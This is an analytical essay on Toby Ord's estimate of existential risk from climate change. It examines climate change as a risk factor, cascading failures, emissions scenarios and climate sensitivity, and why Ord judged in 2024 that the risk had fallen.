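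In a footnote to its 2024 update, 80,000 Hours answers that the risks from AI and pandemics could also be higher than expected, and that climate models have more solid foundations than forecasts about AI. This is a good argument against moving climate change up a ranking of risks. It doesn't support the figure of 1 in 1,000,000, because the climate estimate is still subject to error even if the others are too. Model error makes a direct risk far below 1 in 10,000 hard to defend. It gives no particular reason to choose 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 10,000, so that choice still depends on the first impression.

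### Climate change as a risk factor

The main case that 1 in 1,000 is too low concerns what the number leaves out. Researchers in public health ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, although smoking is not itself a disease. Ord asks the same kind of question about existential risk. The size of a risk factor is

total existential risk now − total existential risk if the factor were absent.

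His main example is war between great powers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that removing any chance of such a war would eliminate about a tenth of the total risk over the next century. A tenth of 1 in 6 is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points, far more than all natural risks combined.

His "very rough" guess for climate change was between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He was thinking less of heat than of how climate change uses up money, attention and goodwill between governments that could otherwise go towards other dangers. Taken literally, his formula also includes the direct risk, since a world without climate change wouldn't have that risk either. The bottom of his range would then equal the direct risk, leaving nothing for indirect effects. He probably meant the range to cover only indirect effects, but he didn't say so.

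The sizes of different risk factors overlap, so adding them would count some risk twice. If climate change leads to a catastrophe by causing a great-power war, removing either climate change or the war would prevent the catastrophe, so the same risk counts in full towards both factors.

Two examples based on Ord's remarks give very different results. In one, extreme warming has a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would make a pandemic that ends humanity's prospects ten times as likely. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. A tenfold increase adds nine times that amount, so the expected addition is

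1/20 × 9 × 1/10,000 = about 1 in 22,000.

If the 1 in 10,000 already allows for the chance of extreme warming, the contribution falls to about 1 in 32,000. Either way, it is far below Ord's direct figure, which is why he found it hard to get such combinations to add much to the risk.

In the other example, which doesn't require extreme warming, Ord suggested that the strain from a moderate amount of climate change might raise the biggest risks, those from AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. He puts these risks at 1 in 10 and 1 in 30, or 13.3 per cent together. Those estimates already include the effects of climate change, so without the strain the total would be 13.3 ÷ 1.1, or 12.1 per cent. The strain would therefore add 1.2 percentage points, which is about 270 times the result of the pandemic example, twelve times the direct risk, and slightly more than the top of Ord's own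 range.

To stay within his range, the strain would have to raise those two risks by between 0.8 and 8 per cent. Nobody has measured such an effect. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of AI risk. Setting that at 1 in 100 and keeping the other numbers gives 0.4 percentage points. Ord described his figures as a sketch, said few people had tried to improve on them, and invited others to put together the scariest case they could.

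Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 doesn't settle the question, because he models the risk of climate change leading to war, while Ord's larger example involves weakened cooperation. Halstead also argues that dangers with greater direct risks should generally have greater indirect effects, which would mean climate change has much smaller indirect effects than AI or engineered pandemics. Great-power war fits this rule poorly, because Ord treats it as one of the largest risk factors but doesn't class it as an existential risk in itself.

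In its earlier profile, 80,000 Hours made a similar inference, guessing that the indirect risk was at most ten times the direct risk. A commenter on *Climate change problem profile*, jackva, objected that the two risks need not be related, so the indirect risk could be large even if the direct risk were negligible. The current profile puts the indirect risk at about a hundred times the direct risk. This ratio has no firmer basis than the earlier one, and the change suggests that jackva was right.

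### Cascading failures

Ord acknowledged that researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge consider climate change a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of risk factors and the collapse of civilisation. The best-known statement of that view is "Climate Endgame" (2022), by Luke Kemp and co-authors, which 80,000 Hours recommends to readers who want the opposing case. The paper argues that the worst outcomes are dangerously under-studied and the greatest danger may come from failures that spread from one system to another. For example, a drought might ruin harvests in several exporting countries. If those countries then banned exports, food prices could rise, governments could fall, and a border dispute that diplomats would once have contained could turn into a war.

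Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, points out that long chains like this need many rare things to happen together, though he grants that there may be many such chains. Ord made the same point about double catastrophes. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. Hilton adds that a large catastrophe is still far from an existential one.

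Kemp's side disputes that the two events are independent. If the first event makes the second ten times as likely, both will happen 1 time in 1,000. Climate change could also do harm after a catastrophe it did not cause. 80,000 Hours notes that survivors of a nuclear war would find it harder to rebuild if earlier generations had already burned the accessible fossil fuels. In that case, climate change, or the burning that caused it, could turn a recoverable collapse into a permanent one.

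The two sides have argued most concretely about food. In the discussion of *Climate change problem profile*, one commenter cited projections that food consumption per person will rise by 2050 even with 2.5°C of warming. A member of the Cambridge centre answered that sudden shocks matter more than averages. The first commenter replied that food prices had risen by about 200 per cent between 2004 and 2011, more than any effect of climate change in the studies they had seen. Those years included a global financial crisis, so the world has already survived a mild case of several systems failing together, though not one in which harvests failed year after year.

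Economic models can't settle the question, because most leave out war and mass migration. *The most important climate change uncertainty* argues that a model can't estimate the likelihood of something it excludes. The post adds that this is no reason to think the risk of collapse is high. "Climate Endgame" can't show that 1 in 1,000 is too low either, because it sets out a research programme and gives no probability of an existential catastrophe.

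Matthew Burgess and two colleagues published a reply warning against overstating catastrophic risks as well as understating them. They argued that climate research already pays too much attention to implausibly high emissions. Kemp and his co-authors answered that extreme climate change covers much more than the highest emissions pathway. The climate may be more sensitive than expected, and a fragile society could fail at a level of warming that a sturdier one would survive. If they are right about fragility, lower projected emissions reduce the total risk by less than they reduce the chance of extreme warming.

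## Why did Ord say in 2024 that the risk had fallen, and was that right?

Four years after his book came out, Ord reassessed the book's largest risks in *The Precipice Revisited* and concluded that the risk from climate change had fallen. His reasons concerned emissions and climate sensitivity. He reported nothing new about the damage that warming will do.

Ord did not give a new figure to replace 1 in 1,000. He said he had rounded most of his estimates to the nearest factor of ten and that none had moved very far. If the climate risk had halved, his table would still list it as 1 in 1,000.

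### The two updates

Ord's first reason was that the world is clearly not on RCP 8.5. He put the actual path somewhere between the lower two of the four original pathways, RCP 2.6 and RCP 4.5. Much of the existential risk comes from the worst cases, so he counted even a move to the middle of the range as a reduction, though many people had hoped for faster emissions cuts.

The second update is about climate sensitivity, for which the IPCC's "likely" range of 1.5 to 4.5°C had barely changed in forty years. Its latest assessment narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C. Ord also says the IPCC now considers it 95 per cent likely that the sensitivity is below 5°C. He gets this from a 90 per cent range by splitting the remaining 10 per cent evenly above and below it, the same method he used for his earlier 1 in 6 chance of more than 4.5°C.

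Scientists narrowed the range by combining three kinds of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, the temperature record since the nineteenth century, and reconstructions of ancient climates. Each alone allows a wide range of values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we would be three times as likely to see each kind of evidence if the sensitivity were 3°C as if it were 5°C. If their errors are independent, the three together favour 3°C over 5°C by 27 to 1.

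In 2020 a team of climate scientists did a full calculation of this kind and found a two in three chance that the sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C. All three kinds of evidence were hard to reconcile with a value below 2°C. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C came from ancient climates, since a very sensitive planet should have cooled more in the ice ages than the reconstructions show. The modern temperature record is less useful for ruling out high values, because air pollution particles reflect sunlight and have offset an uncertain amount of warming.

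### How far could the figure fall?

Ord never broke his climate estimate into parts, so any illustration of how the updates might change it has to use invented numbers. Suppose again that his 1 in 1,000 combined a 10 per cent chance of more than 6°C of warming with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if that happened. If the updates cut the chance of that much warming to 1 per cent, the risk falls to 1 in 10,000.

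Suppose only half of the original risk came from warming above 6°C and the rest from lower warming. The updates would then reduce only the first half, and the total would fall to about 6 in 10,000, which Ord would still round to 1 in 1,000.

In 2020 Ord said the figure came mainly from unknown mechanisms. In the talk, he said a lot of the risk came from scenarios in which the climate responds more strongly than expected. It isn't clear which account is closer to his thinking. Both can be true if undiscovered dangers are more likely on a much hotter planet. But if many of them could appear at 3°C, the updates remove much less of the risk.

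A tenfold cut in the chance of extreme warming is realistic. Halstead estimates that the chance of reaching 6°C on current policy once seemed to be more than 10 per cent and is now well below 1 per cent. He puts the most likely warming on current policy at about 2.7°C and the chance of 4°C at around 5 per cent. His estimates reflect both lower emissions and the narrower range for climate sensitivity, so they don't show how much each contributed.

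A rough calculation can separate the two. By the earlier formula for eventual warming, 900 parts per million of carbon dioxide (RCP 8.5 in 2100) leads to 6°C if the sensitivity is about 3.6°C. At 550 parts per million (RCP 4.5), 6°C requires a sensitivity of about 6.2°C. The table's probabilities for these thresholds come from two lognormal curves, which are bell curves with a stretched upper side. The old curve has a sixth of the probability below 1.5°C and a sixth above 4.5°C. The new one has a sixth above 4°C and a twentieth above 5°C.

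| Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Chance of eventually passing 6°C, old sensitivity range | Chance with the new range |
|---|---|---|
| 900 (RCP 8.5 in 2100) | 29% | 27% |
| 550 (RCP 4.5 in 2100) | 6% | 1% |

On RCP 8.5, the highest pathway, the narrower range for climate sensitivity makes almost no difference, because the 3.6°C sensitivity needed to reach 6°C of warming is well within it. On RCP 4.5, reaching 6°C requires a sensitivity at the far upper end of the distribution, where the new evidence has removed most of the probability. Lower emissions therefore account for most of the fall in risk, and the narrower range reduces the risk mainly if the world has already left RCP 8.5.

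The 1 per cent figure is the least reliable in the table because it depends on the shape of the curve well beyond the values for which the IPCC gives probabilities. The calculation also leaves out other greenhouse gases and assumes that carbon dioxide stays at its 2100 level.

### Cutting a risk and learning that it was smaller

Ord distinguishes two ways a risk can fall. The change in emissions is causal, because people responded to the threat and emitted less than they otherwise would have. The change in estimated climate sensitivity is evidential, because scientists learned that the climate had probably never been as sensitive as they feared.

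The emissions update is also partly a change in what we know. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, the climate researchers Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain that the designers of RCP8.5 picked it from around the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use rises fivefold by 2100, and people turn coal into motor fuel once oil runs short. Many users nevertheless treated the scenario as "business as usual".

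RCP 8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming by 2100 than a new scenario based on current policies. Hausfather and colleagues credit policy and technology with only about 0.7°C of that difference. They reach this figure by comparing the new scenario with the old no-policy scenarios, which averaged about 3.5°C of warming. They admit that nobody can know where the world was heading. If the average is a fair guess, more than half of the apparent improvement comes from dropping a scenario that was never likely.

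The reason the risk fell doesn't affect its size today, but it does affect whether the risk could rise again. A government could undo some of the fall by repealing climate policies, but only new evidence could undo the part that came from evidence about how sensitive the climate is.

### Emissions since the talk

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes the Emissions Gap Report, a yearly comparison of countries' emissions with their climate goals. *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026), from IIASA, an Austrian research institute whose staff worked on the latest edition, gives its projections. Current policies could bring 2.8°C of warming this century and more after that. The projection for this century falls to 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, and to 2.1°C if they also reach their net-zero targets.

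The trend is less encouraging than it was when Ord gave his talk. *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (PBL, 2025), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency, reports that the projection for current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in one year, partly because of changes in method. In the 2026 edition, that projection stayed at 2.8°C, and the projection based on pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C. IIASA attributes the increase to changes in participation in the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. These projections are rough. *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal 'in the next few years'* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that another UN study, published seven weeks earlier, projected 2.6°C on current policies.

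On this evidence, Ord's estimate of the world's emissions path was slightly too low. Halstead matched current policy to RCP 4.5 and about 2.7°C, so a projection of 2.8°C puts the world at RCP 4.5 or a little above. The world would end up well between the lower two pathways only if countries met their net-zero targets, and their present policies fall far short of those.

He was right about RCP 8.5, though. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were close to those of 2024. They have grown by an average of 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, compared with 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015. According to IIASA, every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming. Long-term warming so far is 1.4°C (Carrier Management, 2026). At IIASA's rate, another century would add about 2°C, and reaching 6°C would take more than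 two centuries.

The scientists who design scenarios for the next IPCC report have also dropped the highest pathway. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, write that the emissions in RCP 8.5's successor "have become implausible", given cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. The seven replacement scenarios lead to 1.6 to 3.3°C of warming in 2100, and the one closest to current policy leads to 2.9°C, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*. The top scenarios in the previous three rounds of IPCC reports all reached about 4.6 to 4.9°C.

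A scenario described as "implausible" could still be likely enough to matter when the risk in question is 1 in 1,000. Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is not negligible. They describe this as a subjective judgement, give no probabilities, and accept that the future could fall outside their range. Their scenarios also assume that climate change does no damage to the economies producing the emissions. This assumption matters most in the hottest scenarios.

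A scenario could thus be too unlikely to justify months of supercomputer time and still matter for existential risk, though it probably doesn't matter much here. If emissions like those in RCP 8.5 still have a 1 in 100 chance, they would add about 1 in 37,000 to the total risk, using the 27 per cent from the table and the invented 1 per cent chance of catastrophe above 6°C.

### Warming that arrives later

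The new high scenario, in which governments roll back climate policy and clean technology advances more slowly, reaches 3.3°C in 2100. Hausfather and colleagues give a range of 2.5 to 4.4°C to allow for uncertainty about how the climate will respond. For the medium scenario, they put the chance of 4°C or more by 2100 at about 2 per cent, somewhat below Halstead's 5 per cent. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* warns that with higher sensitivity or stronger carbon feedbacks, warming could "still easily exceed 4°C". "Easily" is too strong even for the high scenario, where 4°C is in the upper part of the range and 6°C is far above it.

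But warming continues after 2100. By about 2150 the high scenario gets as hot as RCP 8.5 was supposed to be in 2100, and the medium one reaches about 3.7°C. This has started an argument about whether RCP 8.5 is really gone. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of the scenario, thinks its defenders are bringing it back under another name. In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) accuses Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells of doing this in a newspaper article that called the new scenarios "forecasts".

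Pielke is right that they aren't forecasts, and the high one explores what might happen if policy fails. Someone estimating existential risk still has to consider it, because policy might fail. But most of the later warming falls outside Ord's figure anyway, because his hundred years end around 2120 and a catastrophe after that date counts only if humanity has already passed the point of no return. Warming continues for as long as people emit carbon dioxide, so people alive in 2120 could still prevent much of the warming projected for 2150 and beyond, unless a feedback had already become unstoppable.

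### Record heat and the narrower sensitivity range

Balkan Green Energy News' *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years* notes that 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. A single year is weak evidence of the long-run trend, but a run of hot years could mean that the climate is more sensitive than the IPCC thinks. Utrecht University cites the faster warming of recent years as a reason not to rule out warming of more than 4°C.

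In the online discussion of Ord's talk, one participant had assumed the heat was a random spike but grew more worried the longer it lasted. Another replied that the warming trend since 2009 was within the range climate models projected, although both the observations and the models are noisy.

The most prominent challenge to the narrower range comes from James Hansen, formerly NASA's leading climate scientist. In papers published in 2023 and 2025, he and his colleagues estimated the sensitivity at about 4.5 to 4.8°C. They argue that the last ice age was colder than the IPCC assumed, which would weaken the evidence that did most to rule out high values. They also argue that pollution had been hiding more warming than scientists realised, and that some of this warming appeared when ships switched to cleaner fuel in 2020. Critics reply that other reconstructions show a milder ice age, and that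 most estimates of the effect of cleaner shipping are several times smaller than Hansen's.

Other research uses the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. Satellites show that the imbalance has grown since 2001. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported in 2025 that climate models with low sensitivity, especially below 2.5°C, fail to reproduce this growth. Their result makes low sensitivity less likely, but it does little to distinguish 3.5°C from 5°C, the difference that matters for extreme warming.

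Suppose Hansen is right that the sensitivity is 4.5°C. The IPCC's range doesn't exclude this, and the new curve used for the table gives about a 9 per cent chance of a value at least that high. The planet would eventually warm by 4.4°C at 550 parts per million, and by 6°C at about 700. A sensitivity that high would undo most of the second update and make the coming centuries far more dangerous for billions of people. But extreme warming would still require much higher emissions than current policies imply, so the first update would still hold.

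### Damage at lower temperatures

The best objection to Ord's conclusion is that he left out how much harm a given amount of warming would do. A commenter on the talk pointed out that the IPCC now expects severe impacts at lower temperatures than it did in 2014. The IPCC's "reasons for concern" diagram covers five broad categories of harm, such as extreme weather and threatened ecosystems, and some of its global risk levels now begin at temperatures roughly a degree lower. Hausfather and colleagues likewise say that the risk in all five categories has risen for any given amount of warming.

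The commenter found it a little suspicious that every category had shifted in the same direction just as high warming became less likely, and expected the lower temperatures to matter more overall. Someone replied that the shift was "a serious negative update", though they were unsure what the diagram measured. They suggested that "mixed" might be a better summary for climate than "down".

The diagram doesn't measure the chance that civilisation collapses for good, so it can't be converted directly into existential risk. But we can test how much a shift of that size would matter by supposing that 5°C of warming is now as dangerous as 6°C seemed before. On RCP 4.5 with the new sensitivity range, the chance of eventually passing 5°C is about 4 per cent. That is close to the 6 per cent chance of passing 6°C under the old range, so the bad news about damage would cancel much of the good news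 about sensitivity. The 4 per cent chance is still only about a seventh of the 29 per cent for RCP 8.5.

How far that improvement should lower Ord's estimate depends on how likely he thought RCP 8.5 was in 2020. If he gave it a 1 in 5 chance and gave RCP 4.5 the other 4 in 5, his starting chance of passing 6°C was about 11 per cent, and it has fallen to 4 per cent, a factor of less than three. He would still be right that the risk had fallen, but the new risk could well round to the same 1 in 1,000.
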